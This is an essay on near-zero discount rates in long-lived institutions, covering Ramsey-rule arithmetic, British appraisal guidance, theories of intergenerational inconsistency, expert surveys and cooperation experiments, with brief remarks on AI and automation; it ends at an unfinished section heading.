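# Near-Zero Discount Rates in Long-Lived Institutions: How They Were Chosen, How Long They Lasted, and What This Suggests for Governance in an Age of AI

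## What a near-zero discount rate is, and what counts as keeping one

A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a government, fund or company marks down a future cost or benefit when comparing it with one today. At the rates common in public finance, the markdown is modest over five years and almost total over three hundred. The choice of rate therefore strongly affects how much a flood defence or a nuclear waste store is worth to the people paying for it now. A few institutions have chosen rates close to zero, or rules with a similar effect, which give people living a century or more from now nearly the same weight as people alive today.

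Reflective governance means deliberately postponing irreversible decisions so that people can think them through. Its most ambitious version is the long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity, once safe from catastrophe, would delay such decisions while it worked out what it values, perhaps with the help of advanced AI. A society that did this would have to keep caring about the far future for a very long time. The record of institutions that have already tried to do so is the closest thing to evidence on whether people can.

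### The arithmetic

Take £1 million due in 100 years. Its value today, or present value, is the sum divided by 1 + r once for every year of waiting, where r is the discount rate:

present value = £1,000,000 / (1 + r)^100

At a discount rate of 0.1%, £1 million due in 100 years is worth about £905,000 today, and at 7% it is worth about £1,150. Both rates are real, meaning they are adjusted for inflation.

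| Yearly rate | £1 million due in 30 years | Due in 100 years | Due in 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £970,000 | £905,000 | £741,000 |
| 1.4% | £659,000 | £249,000 | £15,400 |
| 3.5% | £356,000 | £32,000 | £33 |
| 7% | £131,000 | £1,150 | less than a penny |

Governments or eminent figures have backed most of these rates. *The Future, Now*, a review of the field by Groom, Drupp and colleagues (2022), traces much of the modern argument to the Stern Review of climate economics, which advocated 1.4%. The paper also gives 7% as the higher of two rates in American guidance. The British government used a headline rate of 3.5% until the autumn of 2026, when it moved to 3% (University of York, 2026).

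Whether a discount rate counts as near zero depends on the horizon. At 1.4% a year, a benefit keeps about a quarter of its value if it is a century away, but only about a sixty-fifth if it is three centuries away. A planner with the longer horizon would hardly consider that rate near zero.

### Impatience and the rest of the rate

Only part of a discount rate is impatience. Economists usually take one apart with the Ramsey rule, which owes its name to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

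r = δ + μg

Here δ (delta) is pure time preference, the reduction in the weight given to future wellbeing only because it comes later. The yearly growth of consumption per person is g, and μ (mu) is how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If μ is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone who has twice as much. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, a study the British finance ministry commissioned, preferred a μ of 1.25. At that value, an extra pound counts 2.4 times as much if it goes to someone with half the income.

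The rule follows from measuring social welfare as the sum of wellbeing over all years, with each year's wellbeing discounted at the rate of pure time preference, δ. If people get richer at a rate of g a year, an extra pound in year t adds e^(−μgt) times as much wellbeing as an extra pound today. Discounting that wellbeing at δ multiplies this by e^(−δt). The product is e^(−(δ + μg)t), so the value of an extra pound falls at a rate of δ + μg a year.

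The growth term, or wealth effect, can be large. Suppose a finance ministry sets δ at zero, takes μ as 1 and expects growth of 2%. In 100 years people will consume about 7.2 times as much as they do now, so an extra pound will do them about a seventh as much good, and £1 million due then is valued at £138,000 today. The ministry gives those people's wellbeing full weight and discounts at 2% only because they will be richer. An economist who thinks it wrong to count people for less because they are born later can therefore set δ at zero and still recommend an overall discount rate of 2% or 3%.

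"Near-zero" can therefore describe δ, at about 0–0.5%, or the whole rate, at about 0–2%, and one is often near zero when the other is not. Under HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British guidance in force until late October of that year, officials appraising a scheme with a horizon beyond 50 years had to run a second calculation that left out δ. The rate in that calculation still began at 3%, because it included the wealth effect and an allowance for catastrophe, and it fell to 0.86% only after 300 years.

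A discount rate can also be low for reasons other than a low δ. Freeman and Groom recommended a rate of 1.5% for pandemic preparedness and similar schemes without changing δ. The rate is low because the benefits of such schemes come when society is in trouble and a pound is worth most. A country that expected its people to stop getting richer would also arrive at a low rate.

A rate based on a view of welfare in this way is called a social time preference rate. The rival approach, social opportunity cost, sets the rate at what the money could earn elsewhere, for instance in the private investment that taxes and public borrowing displace. The two rates would be equal in a perfectly competitive economy with no uncertainty, as Groom and colleagues explain, but taxes and imperfect capital markets make them differ, and opportunity cost usually gives the higher rate.

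The opportunity cost argument for a high discount rate need not rest on impatience. Imagine a scheme that costs £32,000 now and delivers £1 million in a century, so that it roughly breaks even at 3.5%. The same £32,000, invested at 7%, would grow to about £28 million, which the people of that time would presumably prefer. But they would get it only if someone invested the money and several generations then left it alone. Groom and colleagues add that market rates for extremely long periods hardly exist, that the ones that do exist may reflect risks unlike those of a public project, and that what households save for themselves need not show how a society would weigh its descendants if asked. I think the need for generations to leave the money alone is the serious difficulty here, because it makes the case for a high rate depend on the patience in question.

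Some governments also use a declining discount rate, which applies a lower yearly percentage to more distant years. The main argument for it rests on uncertainty, not ethics. Suppose the right rate for the coming century is either 1% or 5%, with even odds. Then £1 million due in a hundred years is worth £370,000 today at 1% and £7,600 at 5%. The average, £189,000, corresponds to a steady rate of about 1.7%, below the midpoint of 3%, because the 5% case adds almost nothing to the average. Over ten years, the same even odds give a steady rate of about 2.8%.

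The argument works only if the uncertainty lasts, because good and bad decades that soon cancel out produce little decline. Freeman and Groom found this in British consumption data for 1830 to 2025. The ordinary ups and downs of growth were too mild and short-lived to justify much of a fall in the discount rate. Only doubt about whether the economy might settle into lasting slow growth could justify one. A declining schedule is therefore compatible with any value of δ.

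### Where institutions write patience down

Near-zero discount rates appear in four places: appraisal guidance, funds' spending rules, safety standards, and pre-funding, which means setting money aside now for a cost due decades later.

The rate itself is easiest to find in appraisal guidance, which tells officials how to compare the costs and benefits of a proposal. British departments and their agencies must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013, last updated 28 October 2026) when they develop proposals that involve significant public spending. Ministers can still approve a scheme with poor figures or turn down one with good figures.

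A spending rule limits how much the managers of a fund may draw each year, so it divides money between generations even though it contains no discount rate. If a fund of £100 million earns 3% a year after inflation and pays out 3%, it can pay £3 million a year forever. If the managers draw 5% instead, the fund and its payments both shrink by about 2% a year, and the annual payment falls from £5 million to roughly £660,000 after a century.

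Inferring δ from such a rule gives odd results. If the fund were its beneficiaries' only income, level payments would mean zero growth, and the Ramsey rule with a 3% return would then give a δ of 3%, which looks like strong impatience. Yet someone maximising total wellbeing with δ at zero would pay the living less than £3 million, so that the money could grow for later generations. Managers who pay every generation the same are following a principle of equal shares, which δ measures poorly.

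A safety standard limits harm without converting it into money. A regulator who limits the radiation dose from a waste store can apply the same limit to a person living 10,000 years from now as to a neighbour today, so the distant harm counts in full. By contrast, discounting at even 0.1% a year would reduce £1 million of damage in 10,000 years to a present value of about £46. A limit that loosens after a certain date brings back a kind of discount, whatever the regulator's reasons.

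Pre-funding also uses a rate, but that rate is a forecast of investment returns rather than a weight on anyone's wellbeing. A company that must pay a bill of £1 million in 100 years needs £32,000 today if its investments will earn 3.5%, and £249,000 if they will earn 1.4%. The company shows patience by setting money aside now and forecasting cautiously. If it sets aside £32,000 and earns only 1.4%, the fund will hold about £129,000 when the bill arrives, and people who had no part in the decision will have to pay the rest.

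### Three tests of a low rate

A low discount rate in a document is weak evidence that an institution is patient. The evidence is stronger if someone chose the rate on purpose rather than deriving it from low market interest rates, if the rate changed decisions, and if it survived a change of government, a crisis or a rise in interest rates.

The purpose of a low rate is hard to judge when market yields and the welfare calculation agree. In June 2026 the real yield on British government bonds ran from 1.7% at ten years to 2.2% at twenty and thirty. Freeman and Groom, starting from the Ramsey rule, reached 1.875% for a risk-free rate and rounded it to 2% after looking at those yields, at surveys and at foreign practice. Nobody could tell from the 2% alone whether it came from the market or the welfare calculation. The Dutch case is clearer. Groom and colleagues describe a rate that the Netherlands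 tied to the cost of government debt, which was negative when they wrote. A rate like that can be low because borrowing is cheap, without anyone having decided to favour the future. Better evidence of purpose comes from periods when the market and official rates diverge, or from a published reason that refers to future people.

Whether a lower discount rate changes a decision depends on the project. Suppose a sea wall costs £100,000 and will prevent £1 million of damage in 100 years. It passes at any rate below about 2.3%. If a government cuts its rate from 3.5% to 3%, the present value of the benefit rises from £32,000 to £52,000, which is still too little to justify the wall. A government can also require a calculation at a lower rate without using it to decide. In Britain, officials had to explain how the result of the calculation without δ differed from the main one, but they did not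 have to act on the difference. Freeman and Groom recommended abolishing this extra calculation because they thought an appraisal should rest on a single best estimate. They proposed that officials publish the undiscounted benefits year by year so that people could argue about fairness separately.

A change of government, a crisis and a rise in interest rates each test a near-zero discount rate differently. A new government inherits a rule that its own members never promised to keep. In a crisis, money in hand becomes more valuable, and a fund for later generations is an obvious place to find it. When safe bonds yield nothing, an official who discounts at 1% gives up very little, but when interest rates rise and those bonds yield 4%, the same official has to defend projects that earn less than the bonds would. A rule that has faced none of these pressures is untested, however long it has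 stood. An institution can also keep the wording of its rule while making more and more exceptions, so its withdrawals, approvals and payments are better evidence than the text. The British government has now committed to reviewing its discount rate every five years, according to the University of York, and each review will give ministers an opportunity to raise or lower it.

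## Theory: the case for a zero rate and why groups may not hold to it

The moral argument for setting pure time preference (δ) at zero is about 150 years old. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher, wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that the date at which people live cannot affect the value of their happiness "from a universal point of view". The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), attributed impatience to a defect of perception that makes future pleasures look smaller than they are, and thought governments had a duty to protect unborn generations from it. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". Roy Harrod, an Oxford economist writing in 1948, considered pure time preference a polite name for rapacity.

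On this view, a person's date of birth, like their place of birth, has no bearing on how much their suffering matters. Anyone who defends a positive δ must therefore name some morally relevant factor that tends to accompany a later date. Greater wealth does not qualify, because the growth term in the Ramsey rule already accounts for it.

Ramsey himself was less strict in private. Before the paper appeared, he told a Cambridge discussion society that the end of the world was too far off to trouble him much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) reports the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was describing his personal discount rate to his friends and a rate for public decisions in the paper. On this explanation, someone who discounts the future in their own life can consistently vote for a government that gives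 it more weight.

Some economists would rather infer society's patience from what people save. Suppose parents give their children's wellbeing half the weight of their own, and save accordingly. If a planner counts the children directly as well as through their parents' concern for them, the children's total weight exceeds a half, so the planner will be more patient than the parents. Groom and colleagues cite theoretical work that reaches this conclusion under fairly general conditions.

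### How much saving a zero rate demands

The best-known objection to a zero δ starts from Ramsey's own figures. He assumed that enjoyment has a ceiling, which he called bliss, and asked how much a community should save on its way there. John Maynard Keynes gave him a short proof of the answer. If a family that saves £300 a year saves £1 less this year, it reaches every later stage 1/300 of a year late, and so loses 1/300 of the yearly gap between bliss and its present enjoyment. The family is saving the right amount when that loss equals the pleasure of spending the pound.

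In Ramsey's illustration, a family with an income of £500 that spends £200 enjoys 3 units of utility a year, against 8 at bliss. The gap is 5 units, and one more pound of spending would add 1/60 of a unit. Dividing the gap by that amount gives 300, so the family should save £300 of its £500. Ramsey conceded that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

Later economists found further problems with a zero rate. In the 1960s Tjalling Koopmans showed that with δ at zero there may be no best plan. If capital stays productive forever, people can improve any plan to enjoy their wealth by waiting a little longer, but if they always wait they never enjoy it. Kenneth Arrow, in *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming* (1999), imagined that only one generation can make an investment that yields a small benefit every year forever. At a zero rate, the benefits add up to more than almost any sacrifice,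 so that generation would have to give up nearly everything it had. Arrow thought no one could be morally obliged to give up that much, so he accepted some discounting.

The strength of the objection depends on how much of a country's income comes from capital. In an economy growing steadily at rate g, capital must also grow at g, so people save g times the capital stock each year. Capital earns r times the stock. With δ at zero, the Ramsey rule gives r = μg, so people should save g/r, or 1/μ, of capital income. At the μ of 1.25 that Freeman and Groom preferred for Britain, that share is 80%. If capital earns 30% of all income, the country saves 24% of its income, which is high but not extreme. If capital earned all income, the country would have to save 80% of it.

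In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) report that the capital share in rich countries has moved between 20% and 40%, and they expect it to approach 100% if machines come to do all the work. The objection from excessive saving is therefore fairly weak for the economies of the past century but would become much stronger in a fully automated one. Adding a tiny δ would barely help, since with an interest rate of 5%, a δ of 0.1% lowers the 80% to about 78%.

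A defender of the zero rate can also accept a limit on what one generation owes and still keep δ at zero. Greaves, in the survey *Discounting for climate change*, separates which outcomes are better from what people must do to bring them about. Many moral philosophers hold that people may sometimes decline to produce the best outcome because it would require too great a sacrifice from them. A government that takes this view can count future wellbeing in full and still refuse to tax the living beyond some point. Raising δ would be a clumsy way to get the same result, because it would also reduce the weight of distant harms that the living could prevent with little sacrifice.

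### Family ties and the risk of extinction

Greaves describes a related view on which people may give some priority to their "nearest and dearest". Parents who favour their children over strangers are not making a mistake, and perhaps a generation may favour its children over people ten generations away. But this partiality does not fall at a steady yearly rate. If concern halved with each generation of 30 years, someone's descendants in 300 years would get about a thousandth of the weight of that person's contemporaries. Few people think a living stranger on another continent deserves so little, and a distant descendant is presumably owed at least as much as a stranger. Once the family tie has faded, kinship gives no reason to prefer the year 2400 to the year 2500. It could justify a discount over the first few generations, but the weight would then level off.

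The risk of extinction is the one reason for a positive δ that even strict believers in impartiality accept. Sidgwick allowed for it when he noted that future people are less certain to exist. If humanity has a constant yearly chance h of dying out, people t years from now will exist with probability e^(−ht), and their expected wellbeing is discounted exactly as if δ were h. The Stern Review set δ at 0.1% to allow for this risk, which implies a chance of nearly 10% that humanity will die out within a century. A δ of 1% on the same grounds would imply a chance of 63%.

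The allowance should cover only risks that remove the beneficiaries altogether. The British finance ministry asked Freeman and Groom whether its own allowance still accounted properly for both "catastrophic" and "systemic" risk. These need different treatment, because a long depression leaves people alive but poorer, which makes a benefit in those years worth more. An official also shouldn't discount for a danger that the project itself would reduce, since that reduction counts as a benefit. And h need not stay constant. It would have to be very low before a long reflection could begin, so by then this would be only a weak reason to discount.

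### How a planner breaks a plan

Ramsey's calculation explicitly assumes that the community will always have the same motives for saving, so that no later generation selfishly consumes what earlier ones have saved. He also saw how generations could come to disagree about a plan. If people in 1928 used a higher discount rate for the first fifty years than for later ones, they would compare enjoyments in 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, but people alive in 2000 would compare them at the higher one.

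Robert Strotz turned this remark into a general theory in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He showed that unless someone discounts at a constant rate, the plan that looks best today will generally stop looking best later, even if nothing unforeseen happens. Strotz thought that a person who foresaw this dynamic inconsistency could either remove the later choice or settle for the best plan that their later self would follow.

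Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak applied the idea to a chain of generations in *On Second-Best National Saving and Game-Equilibrium Growth* (1968). Suppose each generation gives its own wellbeing a weight of 1 and that of every later generation a weight of one half, however distant. A sacrifice of 10 units by the parents would bring their children 15. The grandparents want the parents to make it, because they count both amounts at one half, and 7.5 is more than 5. The parents refuse, because they count their own loss at the full 10 and their children's gain at only 7.5.

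Each generation of this family gives the years 2100 and 2200 equal weight but puts itself somewhat ahead of everyone who follows. As a result, the family saves less than every generation would like. The grandparents may even save less once they realise that the parents will spend the money. A generation can therefore sincerely write a zero rate into its plans for the distant future, and equally sincere successors may still decline to carry them out.

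### What happens when patient and impatient people decide together

A group can be inconsistent over time even if none of its members is. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) studied groups whose members each discount at a constant but different rate. For example, a group might add up the valuations of two members with equal say, one who discounts at 0% and one who discounts at 5%. A unit of wellbeing next year is worth 1 to the patient member and 0.952 to the impatient one. The average is 0.976, which corresponds to a yearly rate of 2.4%. A unit in 100 years is still worth 1 to the patient member but less than 0.008 to the impatient one. The impatient member therefore has almost no effect on how the group weighs year 100 against year 101, and the group's rate for that choice is about 0.04%.

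| The group compares | Yearly rate, seen from today | Yearly rate when the time comes |
|---|---|---|
| This year and next | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Years 10 and 11 | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| Years 30 and 31 | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| Years 50 and 51 | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| Years 100 and 101 | 0.04% | 2.4% |

Suppose a project would cost 100 units in year 100 and return 101 units in year 101, a gain of 1%. The group approves it today because 1% is more than the 0.04% discount rate it now applies to that year. When year 100 arrives, the group uses 2.4% again and cancels the project, although neither member has changed their mind. The patient member favoured the project all along. The impatient member always opposed it, but gave way at first because the sacrifice was a century off, and fights it when the sacrifice is due.

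The rates in the table fall by the same arithmetic as the declining discount rate that comes from uncertainty. But a planner who is unsure of the right rate may learn more over time and have a good reason to revise the plan, while the two members reverse theirs without having learned anything. Any government that restarts a declining schedule from its highest rate at each new appraisal will produce the same reversals.

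Jackson and Yariv prove that a group cannot, in general, solve this problem by compromising on a constant rate, such as 2.5%, halfway between its members' rates. For example, a proposal might give the group 1 unit now, take away 6 in fifty years and return 6 in a hundred. The patient member gains 1 unit overall. The impatient member discounts the later changes heavily and values the proposal at about half a unit. Both want it, but at 2.5% it is worth about minus a quarter of a unit, so the group would reject a proposal that all its members support. According to Jackson and Yariv's theorem, a group whose members discount differently can avoid both this result and inconsistency only if it follows a single member's discount rate, making that member a dictator, at least in matters of time.

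Voting does not solve the group's problem, because a majority does not always side with the voter of middling patience. Jackson and Yariv give an example with three voters: one cares only about the present, one halves the weight of each successive period, and one weighs all periods equally. Compared with the status quo, plan A changes the next three periods by +1, −6 and +6, and plan B by +2, −6 and +3. The least and most patient voters prefer A to the status quo. The two less patient voters prefer B to A. The two more patient voters prefer the status quo to B. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, and the result depends on the order of the votes.

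Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that the theorem tacitly assumes that the group weighs its members the same way at every date. The group can keep to its plans if each member's weight instead shrinks over time at that member's own discount rate. In the example, the impatient member would start with half the say and have less than 1% of it after a century. The group would then still apply a discount rate of 0.04% in year 100 and carry out the project. So the group can be consistent without starting with a dictator, but only if nearly all the say gradually passes to its most patient member.

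Millner and Heal think this is fair in some settings. They imagine 60-year-old twins, the impatient Ada and the patient Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of hers. A planner who then gave the twins equal weight again would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada, which most people would find outrageous. It is better to divide the money once and let each twin live with her choices.

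They then imagine a country that finds oil and must decide in each generation how much to extract. The people who made the original plan are dead, and new citizens, some patient and some not, decide for themselves. No one has used up a share, so no one has a reason to accept less influence. Millner and Heal consider constant weights more realistic here. Public funds and appraisal rules are nearly always in the same position, since each new electorate has a full set of votes.

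### Why elections shorten a government's horizon

A government of patient people may also act impatiently because it expects to lose power. In *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt* (1990), Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini modelled two parties that like different kinds of public spending. Suppose a party has an even chance of winning each future election and thinks its rival's spending a fifth as valuable as its own. If it leaves a pound unspent, it and its rival are equally likely to spend it later, so the pound is worth 60p to it. Over a four-year term, that equals discounting at about 14% a year, even if everyone in the party has a δ of zero. The party therefore spends the pound now and may borrow another. The less the parties agree and the worse the government's chances of re-election, the more it borrows.

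The discount in this example applies only once. A pound in the next term and a pound in the term after that are each worth 60p to the party, so it is perfectly patient between any two future terms. The family of Phelps and Pollak shows the same pattern. Both parties could therefore honestly support a savings rule that begins after the next election, and the winner will want to postpone it.

Torsten Persson and Lars Svensson describe a different motive in *Why a Stubborn Conservative Would Run a Deficit* (1989). In their model, a conservative government that wants low public spending expects a successor that wants more. It borrows so that the successor will have debts to service and less room to spend. A free-spending government that expects a thrifty successor has the opposite incentive and may leave more money behind than it otherwise would. Turnover alone therefore does not determine whether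 a government will borrow too much or too little. That also depends on what the parties disagree about and, for a public fund, on whether a party expects the money it leaves there to be preserved or spent by its opponents.

### Whether patient people end up with the money

However, there is a serious argument that the preferences of patient people should count for more in the economy over time, because they save more and so should come to own more. Ramsey conjectured that society would eventually divide into patient households that owned all the capital and impatient ones that owned none. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved this for an economy with a fixed number of households that cannot borrow. As the patient save, capital becomes more plentiful and the interest rate falls. Eventually only the most patient household finds the rate high enough to keep its capital, and after a finite time it owns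 all the capital.

Markets can shift the weights as Millner and Heal require without anyone having to take influence away from Ada, because her influence falls as she spends her inheritance.

In *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), the economist Philip Trammell analyses how a donor should divide money between present projects and investment when other funders of the same cause are less patient. In the simplest versions of the model in Trammell's *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021), patient funders spend nothing early on and impatient funders spend nothing later. The impatient have an advantage, since they can spend freely at the start and leave the later years to the patient. Even so, the smaller a patient donor's share of the money, the more the donor gains, proportionally, by acting on that patience. This is because when nearly everyone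 else spends early, the later years are short of funds and a small sum does a lot of good.

In theory, a patient fund can grow to own a large share of all wealth. Suppose all wealth earns the same return and there are no wages. The fund starts with 1% of the wealth and spends 0.5% of its assets a year, while everyone else spends 3% of theirs. The fund then grows about 2.5 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's wealth, and owns half of all wealth after roughly 180 years.

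The fund needs 180 years of favourable law to get there. A flat tax on all wealth would not slow its relative rise, but an extra tax of 2.5% a year on very large fortunes would stop it. Trammell and Patel discuss progressive taxes on capital, heavier taxes on inheritance, and minimum spending requirements like the 5% that American foundations face, though they note that a 5% minimum would have little effect if returns were much higher. A government could also confiscate the fund. If the chance of that were 1% each year, the fund would have about a 16% chance of lasting 180 years. The risk would probably rise as the fund grew, because a fund that owned a third of the economy would be a tempting target and a political problem.

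The money must also stay with people who share the founder's patience. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Trammell said that people who never tire of accumulating wealth already exist, but that they have not taken over the economy because their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. The economist Alex Imas, also a guest, doubted that most rich people are like this, since they have usually wanted admiration and spent money to get it. *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, an essay in the *Vanderbilt Law Review*, reports that when a foundation's last living donor dies, its administrative costs relative to its grants rise by about 12% and the share of assets it pays out falls by about 7%. Together, these changes look more like managers keeping their institution going for its own sake than like patience.

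The economic result is less robust than it seems. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, model an economy with newcomers who arrive with no wealth and whom existing households do not count as their own. Under some conditions, less patient people then keep part of the capital permanently. Trammell and Patel add that accumulation by the rich has historically raised wages and lowered returns, which spread the gains to workers. They expect patient people to become much more dominant in a fully automated economy, where this effect would disappear and an heir who squandered a fortune could never earn it back.

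There is also a moral objection to holding money back. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, points out that a donor could give $10 billion to poor people now and let them invest it themselves. If they would rather spend it, a donor who invests on their behalf is overruling them. A defender of a zero δ can answer that the recipients' descendants also have claims, and that the recipients, like everyone else, may undervalue those claims. This answer is consistent, but it requires the donor to trust an institution that strangers will run for a century over the judgement of the people it is meant to help.

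Even if patient people come to own most of the wealth, they may not control public decisions, because elections give each citizen one vote regardless of inherited wealth. The argument from accumulation therefore applies best to private endowments and only weakly to a finance ministry or a national fund.

### What commitment can and cannot do

Jackson and Yariv conclude that groups whose members have different discount rates will either reverse their decisions or need commitment devices, meaning arrangements made now that restrict later choices. In these models, the best time to adopt one is long before its restrictions become burdensome, because a member who discounts at 5% will give up control over year 100 in exchange for very little today. For the same reason, if a parliament easily adopts a distant target or a low long-term rate, that is little evidence that later parliaments will keep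 to it.

Most commitments penalize reversal but do not prevent it. In the two-member group, cancelling the project in year 100 is worth about 1.4 units to the group at that date, so a penalty of 2 units would protect the project. A project a thousand times larger would need a penalty of more than 1,400. Savings funds are especially exposed because the temptation to break the commitment grows with the balance. A fund that earns 3% a year and pays nothing out grows to 19 times its original size after a century, while the political penalty for breaking its founding law may be no greater than on the first day, or may have weakened along with the founders' reputations.

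The form of the saving also matters, because a parliament can quickly spend a cash reserve but not a sea wall. Phelps and Pollak's grandparents would do better to build the wall than to leave the parents the money for it, although the parents could still fail to maintain it. Dividing property once, as with the twins, removes the need for repeated joint decisions, but it works only if nobody can divide it again. Trammell and Patel expect wealthy families to invest more in trusts that stop heirs from spending quickly, and note that AI agents may be much easier than people to bind to a policy. An AI trustee could keep heirs from squandering the money, but it would not stop a legislature from changing the law under which the trust exists.

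A perfectly binding rule would stop a generation from drawing on its reserves even when it had an excellent reason to. Ramsey thought his most serious omission was the chance that wars and earthquakes would destroy what people had saved, and a generation that has just lived through such a disaster may have that kind of reason. A rule can allow for this only if someone has the power to decide when the reason is good enough, and a government that merely wants the money will claim that it is. The difficulty is greater for a society that has postponed its largest decisions in order to think about them, because it would want to bind its successors to patience while leaving them free to conclude that their ancestors were wrong about many things, perhaps including patience.

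## Surveys and experiments: how patient experts, citizens and committees are

*Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed over 200 academics who had published on discounting. Their median recommendation for the long-term risk-free rate was 2%, and more than three-quarters of them found that figure acceptable. A working-paper version reported a mean of 2.27% and a range from 0 to 10%. £1 million due in 100 years is worth £1 million today at a rate of 0% and about £73 at 10%.

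Economists who agree on 2% may still disagree about pure time preference (δ), because they may expect different rates of growth. If μ is 1, someone who expects growth of only 1% needs a δ of 1% to reach 2%, and so gives the wellbeing of people living a century from now about 37% of the weight of wellbeing today. For this reason, Drupp and colleagues asked for the components separately. They found that most of the experts did not follow the simple Ramsey rule when recommending a rate, so nobody can infer δ from the popular 2%.

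Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, found that philosophers as a group also strongly supported 2%, even though many philosophers have argued for a zero δ. Their reasons varied. One philosopher held that people may, and sometimes must, give more weight to those near and dear to them. The sample consisted of 29 philosophers with expertise in discounting, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*. With so small a sample, inviting a few different philosophers could have changed the result. Philosophers who reject discounting altogether may also be less likely to specialise in it.

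### The British survey of 2026

Freeman and Groom ran a new survey in January and February 2026 for the British review. Anyone could take part, though they aimed it mainly at academics. They advertised it on social media and through learned societies, emailed 70 contacts at research universities, and used six links to see how each respondent had reached the survey. The finance ministry separately sent it to government departments.

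Respondents gave one value each for δ and μ, and separate forecasts of growth over the next 10 and 100 years. They also gave twelve discount rates, covering four levels of risk and projects of 10, 50 and 100 years. The separate growth forecasts are useful because someone who recommends a lower rate for 100 years than for 10 may simply expect slower growth. But because the form allowed only one δ, a respondent who favoured the next two or three generations and treated everyone after them alike could express that view only in a comment.

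Freeman and Groom told respondents the official values, including a δ of 0.5%, before asking for theirs. People who see a number first tend to answer close to it, so an answer of 0.5% is weaker evidence than if the respondent had seen no figure. The instructions also required a discount rate that officials could apply to many kinds of project. The answers are therefore advice to a finance ministry, and someone who thought δ should be zero might still have recommended another value. One respondent urged the reviewers not to "let the ideal be the enemy of the useful".

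Most respondents wanted to keep a social time preference rate rather than switch to one based on opportunity cost. Freeman and Groom drew partly on the survey when they recommended leaving δ at 0.5%. CETEx's *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book*, a submission to the same review, called for a δ of zero to avoid discounting future generations. CETEx also questioned whether the official growth figure of 2% was still valid, given slower growth and environmental damage.

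These surveys are not fully independent of one another. Freeman, Groom, Drupp and Nesje wrote both the 2018 study and the study of philosophers. Freeman and Groom then led the British review, and Drupp and Nesje joined the expert panels that advised it. The 2% figure on which the surveys agree may still be right, but a survey by a different team, with different questions, would test it better than another by the same team.

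### What the public supports

Few people could name a discount rate, so researchers ask the public about their concern for future people instead. Fiore Law (2025), in *Mapping and increasing Americans' actual and perceived support for initiatives protecting future generations*, compared Americans' own support for such initiatives with the support they believed others had. The gap between the two is an example of pluralistic ignorance, in which many people hold a view but wrongly think others do not. Attempts to increase concern for later generations raised support modestly, though the evidence was mixed. Fiore Law concludes that policymakers can confidently adopt these initiatives because the public supports them.

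That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a respondent can support an initiative without giving anything up. To estimate a discount rate, a researcher would have to ask people to trade present benefits against future ones. For example, someone who valued £1,000 for people today and £2,700 for equally rich people in 50 years the same would be discounting at about 2% a year. Someone who required £11,500 would be discounting at 5%, but might express just as much concern for future generations in a poll.

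People's mistaken beliefs about each other may matter more than how much they care about future generations. A citizen who would save for the future if others did, but expects them to spend, has little reason to save alone. *Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations* (2025) suggests that correcting such mistakes could help people act together.

### A pool that later groups inherit

In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues tested what happens when people who care about their successors share a resource with people who do not. They put participants into groups of five and gave the first group a pool of 100 units, from which each member could take up to 20. If the group took no more than 50 units, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, every later group got nothing. Each group had an 80% chance of being followed by another.

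When members chose individually, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10 units. But of the 18 pools due to pass to a second group, only 4 survived that long. Two remained by the third group and none by the fourth. In most groups, a minority took enough to exhaust the pool.

Hauser and colleagues then started another 20 pools in which each of the five members voted on how much everyone should take, and each received the median amount. Every pool survived until its game ended. A selfish member would still have voted for 20 units, because nobody gained personally from leaving anything behind.

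Suppose cooperative members always take 10 units and selfish ones always take 20. If 68% of people are cooperative, a group of five whose members choose individually saves the pool only when all five are cooperative, which happens about 15% of the time. With a median vote, three are enough, and the chance rises to about 81%. In the experiment, voting also raised the cooperative share from 68% to 88%, which would bring the chance to nearly 99%. Hauser and colleagues explain the change in behaviour by saying that voting reassures people who will make a sacrifice only if others do.

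Voting worked far better when it bound all five members. In a third version, three members followed the median of their own votes while the other two took what they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the participants' decisions to simulate 10,000 pools over 15 generations, and 84% survived with full voting, compared with 1.5% with partial voting. A savings rule that binds a finance ministry but leaves other public bodies free to borrow might fail in a similar way.

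Restraint in the game did not require much generosity. A restrained group gave up 50 units, and on average four more groups would follow, each able to take 50 if the others were restrained too. The sacrifice could therefore provide 200 units for other people, which made it worthwhile for anyone who valued a stranger's unit at least a quarter as much as their own. When the chance of another group was only 60%, it could provide only 75 units, so the threshold rose to two-thirds. Voting still worked fairly well. A pool's chance of surviving fell by 4.6 percentage points for each ten-point drop in the chance of another group, and by 14.6 points for each ten-unit drop in the safe limit.

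These weights measure generosity towards strangers who come later, which is only part of patience. The next group arrived soon afterwards and were contemporaries of the people who left them the pool. Someone who would leave half the pool to that group might still care very little about people in 2300.

### When nobody knows the limit

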